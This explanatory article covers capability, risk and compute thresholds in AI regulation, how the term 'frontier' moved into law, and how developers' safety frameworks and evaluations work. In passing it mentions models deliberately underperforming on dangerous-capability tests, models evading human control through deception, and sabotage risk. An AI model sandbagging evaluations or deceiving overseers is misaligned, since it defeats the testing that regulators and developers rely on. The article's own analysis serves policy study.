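# Capability thresholds as triggers in AI regulation and how developers use them

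## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model without extra protections if the model can give someone with only basic scientific training real help with a biological weapon. Below the stated level, the developer has to do little beyond testing the model. Once the model reaches that level, the developer has to guard it more closely, report to a government, or halt.

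The largest AI developers write such thresholds into their own safety policies, and governments have built laws on a similar pattern. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of powerful general-purpose models. Each of these laws needs a trigger, a condition that determines when its duties apply. The trigger is usually an easily measured proxy for capability or risk, such as computing power or revenue. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, calls the use of thresholds as triggers "now broadly established" in advanced economies' regulation.

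Regulators used thresholds long before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" under which regulators compare some quantity with a fixed value and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from the record-keeping duties in federal wage law.

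### The five parts of a threshold rule

Besides a quantity and a value, a working rule needs someone to do the measuring, a duty that follows from the result, and a way for a model or firm to stop being covered. An invented model, Heron, made by an invented company, Alder, can serve as an example.

Alder is worried about biological weapons, so it chooses to measure how much Heron helps novices with laboratory work. The California Report sorts the quantities a threshold could use into four families: facts about the developer (staff, revenue), the cost of building the model, properties of the model itself (such as test results), and its impact (such as the number of users). The report advises matching the quantity to the rule's purpose, for example using headcount or revenue to spare start-ups and the model's capabilities to prevent misuse.

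Alder next sets the threshold's value at double, so Heron crosses it if novices with Heron complete a harmless rehearsal of the dangerous work at least twice as often as novices without it. Alder has to fix this number before it sees any results, because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to find the results acceptable. Anthropic's earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), accordingly used the phrase "prespecified level of AI capability". The danger does not increase suddenly at the threshold. A Heron that multiplies success by 1.9 is hardly safer than one that multiplies it by 2.1, but only the second triggers a duty.

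Alder's own staff test Heron with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can give material help with a specified severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes three common methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The least demanding is to compare Heron's scores on standard biology questions with those of an older model that Alder already judged safe. If Heron scores consistently lower, testing can usually stop. If it does not, Alder asks experts what holds novices back, perhaps a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, and checks whether Heron can make up for it. If no such bottleneck remains, Alder can run a simulation in which two groups of novices attempt the same sequence of steps, one with Heron and one without. Low scores at any stage need careful interpretation, because a model may refuse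 to answer or deliberately underperform even though it has the ability.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating its thresholds, its tests and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. If the novices with Heron succeed 2.4 times as often, Alder's framework requires it to protect Heron against theft and add filters that block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds in sequence: a capability threshold that shows when a model needs more safeguards, and an acceptability threshold that determines whether the model may go ahead with those safeguards in place. Crossing a capability threshold therefore seldom bans a model by itself, and Alder can still sell Heron if the filters prove effective.

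Alder can satisfy the duty with good safeguards, without making Heron any less capable. It can also rewrite its policy to raise the threshold. The baseline can change too, because many developers measure what a model adds to the tools people already have. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no protections, Heron adds less, even though it hasn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the resulting problem of "risk creep," in which many models each add a little risk and the total keeps growing, though no single model crosses a threshold. A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

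A developer or model can also leave some legal categories after entering them. California's test for a large developer uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a firm can leave that category if its revenue falls. The amount of computation used to make a model never falls, so a model above a computation threshold stays above it unless the threshold is raised. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, discusses a more unusual approach, in which a law would cover only models that regulators do not yet understand well. A model would drop out as they became familiar with it. American chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances and treats any substance not on it as new.

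### Risk, capability and compute

Heron's threshold was a capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses capability thresholds alongside thresholds for risk and computing power.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of the harm itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule that the chance of criminals using the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

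The arithmetic behind such a rule is simple. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The model's contribution is this figure with the model minus the same figure without it, added up over all kinds of attack. Say that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some fraud, that 2 per cent succeed, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If Heron raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the figure becomes $45 million, of which $25 million is due to Heron. A risk threshold would state whether $25 million is too much.

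Nobody knows these inputs well. Anterola and colleagues estimate the world's yearly damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion (90 per cent confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. Koessler and colleagues give some of the reasons for this uncertainty. There are few past incidents to count, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A risk threshold also gives a company a motive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty leaves plenty of room to do so.

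Applying a capability threshold does not require estimates about the outside world. Alder can find out by experiment what Heron enables a test group to do, without knowing how many would-be poisoners there are. This makes the threshold more reliable, but the harm from Heron also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to disaster and much less how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A threshold can also be too lax if defences turn out weaker than the company assumed. In addition, developers can generally measure capability only after training, which is too late for a rule about whether to train the model.

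A compute threshold is a trigger set at some amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the totals are large enough to be written as powers of ten; 10^25 is ten million billion billion. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled (the speed of the chips, in operations per second, would be the speed of the car). Compute thresholds are relevant to capability because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. A developer can estimate training compute from its budget before training starts, without help from biologists.

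But the compute figure doesn't measure what the model learned. A very large model may be harmless, while a smaller one trained mainly on data about viruses may not be. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions based on stacked proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. Compute is also harder to measure in practice than in theory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check them.

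The closer a threshold is to the harm, the harder it is to apply. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Compute thresholds first identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds trigger the safeguards. Risk thresholds help to decide where the capability thresholds should go. This involves deciding how much risk is tolerable, tracing how a model could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too great. Until risk estimates improve, they would use them to inform these choices but not to determine them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds also treats capability thresholds as the workable compromise, and reports that they are the most common kind in company frameworks.

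### Why regulators want a line

Most of these rules target frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that the term still has no agreed definition. The Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under either definition, an unchanged model stops counting as frontier as others improve. Several laws instead define the term by training compute, so a model that qualifies still does after others surpass it.

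A threshold confines expensive duties to a few models. A legislature could in principle impose the same duties on everyone, but a university laboratory or a five-person start-up could not pay for a trial with two groups of novices, which takes months of expert attention. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts sparing small developers among the main attractions of compute, since training at the leading edge costs millions of dollars and anyone who can afford it can probably afford the cost of compliance. It is harder to decide where to set the threshold. A broad definition subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns, and a narrow one lets dangerous models through.

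Firms also want to know in advance whether a law covers them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that if a law regulated "frontier models" without defining them, some companies would comply needlessly out of caution, others would break the law without meaning to, and courts would have to settle the question. According to its page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology, when it considers revisions to the state's definitions each year, must weigh whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

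Heron's capability threshold does badly on all these criteria. Alder could not know the result before training, the test was complicated, and nobody outside the company could repeat it without its help. Revenue and compute do much better, even though neither is the danger people fear. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that such proxies are popular in regulation because they are easier to administer and communicate, and more predictable for companies.

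A fixed numerical threshold becomes outdated as technology improves. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the government had to raise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. In comments on a draft of the California Report, LawAI accepted that a law needs some threshold and that any threshold will become obsolete, so it wanted definitions that regulators can update quickly.

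### Who draws the line and who measures

In the Heron story, Alder chose the quantity and the value, designed and ran the test, and announced the result, while selling Heron against rivals that had set different thresholds. A bank regulator can set an asset limit and check the balance sheet without needing the bank to define an asset. But a regulator who wants to set a capability threshold needs access to the model, and often needs the company to explain what the model can do and how to test for it.

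Real developers are in much the same position as Alder. Anterola and colleagues find that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often measure against them with internal tests that outsiders cannot check. They also warn that if one company adopts a weaker trigger, others will come under pressure to match it, while all of them can still claim to honour similar commitments. Brundage and colleagues think the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", but there are few outside checkers, probably some hundreds of full-time staff in specialised organisations, and they depend on the developers' goodwill for access to the next model. Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. However, the companies hold most of the knowledge needed for that decision.

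The companies that know most about AI capabilities propose the thresholds, measure their models against them and compete under them. Their advice may be the best available, but it may also favour rules that they already meet or that burden others more. The question is how far these thresholds restrain the companies, how far they benefit them, and what evidence could distinguish the two effects.

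## How "frontier" and "frontier risk" passed from company statements into law

According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the term "frontier AI" moved from research into policy in 2023. Leading developers, or groups that included their staff, wrote several of the texts that brought the term into policy. These texts appeared between a Senate hearing in May and an international summit in November, and they used "frontier" to mean different things.

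### Six months in 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". His opening statement, printed in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), did not specify which capabilities or what level, and did not use the word "frontier". Later in the hearing he proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

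Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the senators that morning for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Under IBM's plan, a small model that screens job applicants could face stricter rules than a very large one that drafts emails. Altman's plan would have placed the stricter rules on the large model, regardless of how customers used it.

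Six days later Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out the idea in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect, audit and restrict any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It also proposed that companies and open-source projects be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The reasoning Altman and his colleagues gave would have exempted everything OpenAI then sold, because they argued that existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies and that applying the same standards to them would dilute the focus on far more powerful ones.

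In July 2023, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) used "frontier AI" for very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety severely. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control through deception.

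The paper had 24 authors. Seven listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and an eighth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mostly from universities and research institutes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two of the three people credited with the leading share of the writing and research, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. Leung and Miles Brundage, another OpenAI author, also appear in the acknowledgements of *Governance of superintelligence*. According to a note in the paper, not every author endorsed every claim and none spoke for an employer.

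On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition did not require a model to be dangerous. Read literally, it excluded every existing model, since none can exceed the best that exists. But the Forum opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, so it evidently meant companies that were surpassing the previous best models. It has since adopted the wider 12-month test.

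Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as possibly the industry's first real lobby and reported that the four companies wanted to help craft regulation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, however, it does not lobby. Its member firms fund it, and it identifies best practices, supports the development of standards and shares information with governments. Even without lobbying, a body that does this work can influence the vocabulary of a law.

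The term "frontier risk" followed in October, when OpenAI published a post on frontier risk and preparedness. The post repeated the Forum's relative definition and said that such models could benefit all of humanity but "also pose increasingly severe risks". OpenAI set up a team to track four kinds of catastrophic risk: individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It called these "frontier risks" in a companion document for the British government's summit.

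The company was free to change that list. It ran a public contest for overlooked dangers and received hundreds of entries, of which roughly 70 per cent stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive. By April 2025, Rijo reports, the framework that grew out of this work tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, but no longer persuasion. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has an entry for harmful manipulation. The phrase "frontier risk" has therefore covered different harms at different times, and in different documents from the same company.

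Two weeks before governments met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the responsible British department announced that it would seek "a global consensus on the risks of Frontier AI", as quoted in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation who was to take part, complained that the government had missed a chance to lead on regulation and had deferred to the industry. Other terms were available. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and it identifies "frontier AI models" as the summit's central term. A commenter quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post for people who work on extreme risks, recalled that Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper had used "highly capable foundation model".

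### Seoul and the legislators

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to a Frontier Model Forum text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, 16 companies signed, and their main promise was to develop and publish safety frameworks. The commitments cover general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The word "match" fixed a flaw in the Forum's 2023 definition, under which a model had to surpass the leading models to count. The new wording clearly includes existing models.

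Legislators were slower to adopt "frontier". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 referred to "dual-use foundation models", which emphasizes danger by borrowing the export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used "covered model", a term indicating only that the law applies to the model. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It does not use "frontier", but it defines the high-impact capabilities behind that risk as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, which is nearly the wording used in Seoul. California put "frontier" into statute with SB 53, and New York followed with its RAISE Act.

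These texts differ in what they compare a model with, and in whether anyone has to show that it is dangerous.

| Text | Who wrote it | What a model is compared with | Where danger comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Three leaders of OpenAI | A fixed but unstated level, far above the models of the day | Assumed above that level |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | A fixed degree of danger | In the definition, as a possibility |
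| Forum announcement, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | The best existing models | Not in the definition |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Published by the British government | The best existing models | Not in the definition |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The best existing models, with a figure for computing power as a presumption | In the name, "systemic risk" |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | A fixed amount of computing power | Not in the definition |

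### Ahead of the rest or dangerous in itself

The two senses of "frontier" cover different models. If AI progress stopped tomorrow at a harmless level, the best models would still be frontier models in the Forum's sense, but there would be none in the white paper's sense. If progress continued and twenty companies could build a model capable of designing a pathogen, all twenty models would be frontier models in the white paper's sense, including those well behind the leader. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* described this mismatch in 2023 and warned that models behind the frontier might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a larger and more varied group of people would have access to them.

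A definition based on danger keeps a law close to its purpose, but someone has to assess the danger before knowing whether the law applies. Anderljung and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. They wanted developers to assess risks before and during training, when nobody yet knows what a model will be able to do, so a definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would have applied too late. They also believed that no general-purpose model of the time had such capabilities, so the narrower definition would have covered none of them. They thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models might meet the broader one.

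In practice, a definition based on danger still relied on comparison with earlier models, because new dangers were most likely to appear in a model better than any before it. Some of the paper's authors would have preferred to make this explicit and define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. They suggested, for instance, covering models trained with more compute than any system already deployed. Another paper from that year, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, had combined closeness to the best existing models with novelty, so that a model of unusual design could count even if it was no more capable than other models.

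The paper's definition also left out some dangerous systems. Researchers had already set a drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and it had proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The program did not count as a frontier model because it did only one kind of task. Anderljung and colleagues thought laws aimed at such specialised tools would regulate them better.

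A definition that only compares models with one another is easy to apply because nobody has to show that a model is dangerous, but it gives no reason to regulate anyone. That takes a separate claim that the best models are dangerous, which OpenAI's October post made in the sentence after its definition. Once "frontier risk" became a set phrase, readers could assume that "frontier" meant dangerous, although the Forum's definition covered only whether a model was ahead of others.

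### Giving a moving word a number

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a binding rule. In an appendix, they considered treating any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous and exempting everything below it. They estimated that such a training run would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. California and New York now use the same figure. This does not show that either legislature took it from the paper, in which Anderljung and colleagues said they had no definite recommendation.

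With a numerical threshold, a regulator can classify a model as "frontier" without having to prove that it is dangerous or that it leads the field. A statutory definition also keeps the term from being read in its everyday sense. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so an undefined "frontier AI" might cover something other than what specialists meant.

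But a fixed threshold stops tracking the frontier as the technology improves, because it covers more and more models while "the most advanced models" remain a small group. The research group Epoch AI, whose count Rijo cites, found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by June 2025. They came from 12 developers, and the earliest was OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023. Newer models had overtaken GPT-4 long before the count, but it was still above the threshold.

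The two meanings of "frontier" would also require changing a compute threshold in opposite directions. Suppose that a dangerous capability and the largest training run both take 10^26 operations this year, and that a legislature sets its threshold there. If better methods halve the computation needed for that capability each year while the largest runs triple in size, then after two years the capability takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations and the largest run uses 9 × 10^26. The legislature would need to cut its threshold to a quarter to keep covering the dangerous capability, or raise it ninefold to cover only the leading models. If it left the threshold unchanged, it would miss some dangerous models and cover some that no longer lead.

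Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering a compute threshold over time by formula, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation, using scores on standard tests to measure how far efficiency had improved. They also recognised that the threshold might need to rise if society builds better defences against a capability once dangerous enough to regulate. The American export limit on supercomputers started at 195 million theoretical operations per second and needed six revisions within a decade. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* treats the episode as "governance misspecification", in which the term or measure written into a law drifts away from the law's purpose.

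Lawmakers who revise a numerical threshold must decide whether "frontier" means the most advanced models of the day or models with dangerous capabilities, however common they are. A developer that asks for a higher threshold because ordinary models have reached the old one is using the first meaning. If it earlier argued for regulation because of the risk of biological weapons, it was using the second, and under that meaning the number of models that have reached the threshold is no reason to raise it.

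### The quarrel over the word

Critics object to the metaphor as well as the definitions. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), written for Jacobin and published on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier date "frontier AI" to at least 2018 and connect it with an older American habit of regarding land as empty and available. They argue that frontiers have long supplied "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that large technology companies have used the image to present themselves as answerable to no law. They compare the race to build AI products with the California gold rush, chiefly because both promised profits large enough to distort people's values.

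This charge only partly fits the 2023 texts, because OpenAI was then asking for a licensing agency, which a company that recognised no law would be unlikely to do. The charge fits later events better. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told lawmakers that the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long", and Fortune (2025) judged his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. OpenAI nevertheless kept the word "frontier" in its formal documents. The term evidently suits a company that wants light rules as well as one that asks for licences, perhaps because it suggests both discovery and danger. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* noted that "frontier" had been well received in Washington before, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act, and that people who used the industry's term might seem more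 sympathetic to the industry.

Critics also complain that the word "frontier" draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. G. Helfrich's 2024 paper in *AI and Ethics* is titled *The harms of terminology: Why we should reject so-called "frontier AI"*. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* lists "hype" among the current readings of the term and describes the critics' view that it turns attention from real harms to hypothetical disasters. *Governance of superintelligence* gives this complaint some support, since it set existing systems aside as no riskier than other internet technologies. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives it less support, since it said that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and that frontier rules should be one part of a wider programme.

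It is harder to show that the word "frontier" led lawmakers to do less about present harms. Many American states have adopted laws against sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025). Williams and Winters, who work for two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, object instead to the word "AI". They argue that a term covering everything from spam filters to chatbots makes every bill look like a vote on progress, which helps companies defeat it. They want laws that identify a type of technology, a setting or an existing harm, such as a ban on chatbots conducting therapy. "Frontier model" is much narrower than "AI", but it identifies a technology only by its rank or size, without specifying a setting or a harm.

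The main argument for so narrow a term is that it spares spam filters and ordinary chatbots from tests for rare and extreme dangers. Anderljung and colleagues argued that clear exemptions matter most for small and academic developers, whose models add little to the overall risk. They also expected smaller firms to build products with more confidence if the maker of the underlying model had already dealt with its dangers. Third Way, an American think tank, cares less about which definition is technically correct than about whether a policy covers the most worrying capabilities.

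Seth Lazar's essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) offers a philosophical reply to the complaint about hypothetical harms. It accepts that speculation about future systems can feed hype and rest on poor predictions, but defends thinking ahead about the limited range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and the societies that will use it. A law about frontier models meets this standard more easily if it names a measurable capability than if it appeals to superintelligence in general.

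Despite that defence, the narrow term still favours those who define it, because they also decide what falls outside it. In 2023 the companies expected to do business on both sides of that line. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, in which rules are bent towards the industry's interests. They wrote that regulators need expertise from the leading companies, whose advice may tilt towards what suits them. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the firms that held licences. They proposed designing institutions able to challenge private interests, and seeking detailed advice from academics and civil society before putting any of the proposals into effect.

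### From crossing the frontier to pacing it

By 2026 the developers' vocabulary was shifting again, towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that makes their successors more capable) and "pacing the frontier" (controlling how fast the leading models advance). Anthropic used the second phrase in the title of a December 2026 paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both ideas had precedents. OpenAI's framework was tracking AI self-improvement by April 2025, and *Governance of superintelligence* had suggested in 2023 that the leading projects might agree to limit capability growth at the frontier to "a certain rate per year".

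To limit the pace of development, a regulator must measure the distance between one model and the next, whereas a threshold only requires knowing whether a model is above it. *Frontier AI Regulation* included an early version of a pace limit among its suggested safety standards. Developers should avoid large jumps, which a standard could define as a multiple of the computing power used to train the largest model already known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. If that model had used 10^26 operations and the permitted multiple were three, the next could use 3 × 10^26. Once testers had found the new model safe, the limit would rise to 9 × 10^26. The limit is based on the largest safe model from any developer, so a company whose largest training run had used 10^25 operations could go straight to 3 × 10^26, thirty times as many.

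## How developers set their own thresholds and how laws bind them to these

Developers wrote the thresholds they apply to their models today. Anthropic publishes its thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in the Frontier Safety Framework. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and Anthropic had done so eight times by July 2026. Since January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so whether a company has broken the law can now depend on how it worded its own framework.

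### The biological weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The policy gives no figure for how much help is significant, whereas the invented company Alder set its threshold at double the success rate of unaided novices.

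The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but would still need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design through use. Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as rivals release more helpful models.

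The policy does not list the tests. Anthropic's first version relied on evaluations chosen in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough below the threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the current version, Anthropic adds that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle the matter. These are reasonable scientific reasons, but the change removes the protection that Alder gained by fixing its pass mark before seeing any results. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence, reasoning and overall judgement of risk, and redacts some passages.

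Anthropic's specialists draft this report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, what they decided. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

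Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. At both companies, the executives who have the final word also run the business that would sell the model.

Anthropic requires a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for any model that crosses its lower threshold. These include classifiers that automatically filter dangerous requests and answers, checks on users who want an exemption from the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic already has these protections and promises to keep them at least as strong. At the higher threshold, it would apply equally strong protections to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers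 on detecting the most worrying routes to a weapon. It also recommends much tighter security across the industry at that threshold, but does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what other companies do.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it judges for itself what is sufficient. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* assigned this level to a model's cybersecurity skills in September 2026. Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement, with thresholds it calls critical capability levels.

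Correctly deciding that a model has crossed a threshold gives little protection if nobody checks that the resulting safeguards work. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as higher than before, though still no more than "low".

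### AI research, where the tests ran out

A developer can use a test to rule out a capability only if the model fails the test. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer be used to rule out a capability.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main dangers from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Partly for that reason, it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage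 for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, even if it stayed below the threshold.

The decision about Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, so even if all 16 had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the chance was small.

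Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

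The survey also contained hints about the expected result. Its opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to employees whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign that these messages had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It also doubted that employees can judge such questions well, because in its own controlled trials software developers had estimated AI's effect on their work poorly.

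METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence appeared only after the release. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right conclusion, but on evidence that METR considered inadequate.

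METR also criticised the threshold itself, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation. AI systems might do all the programming, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

Anthropic's newer threshold partly covers that case. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which makes overall progress ninefold. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, making it 81-fold.

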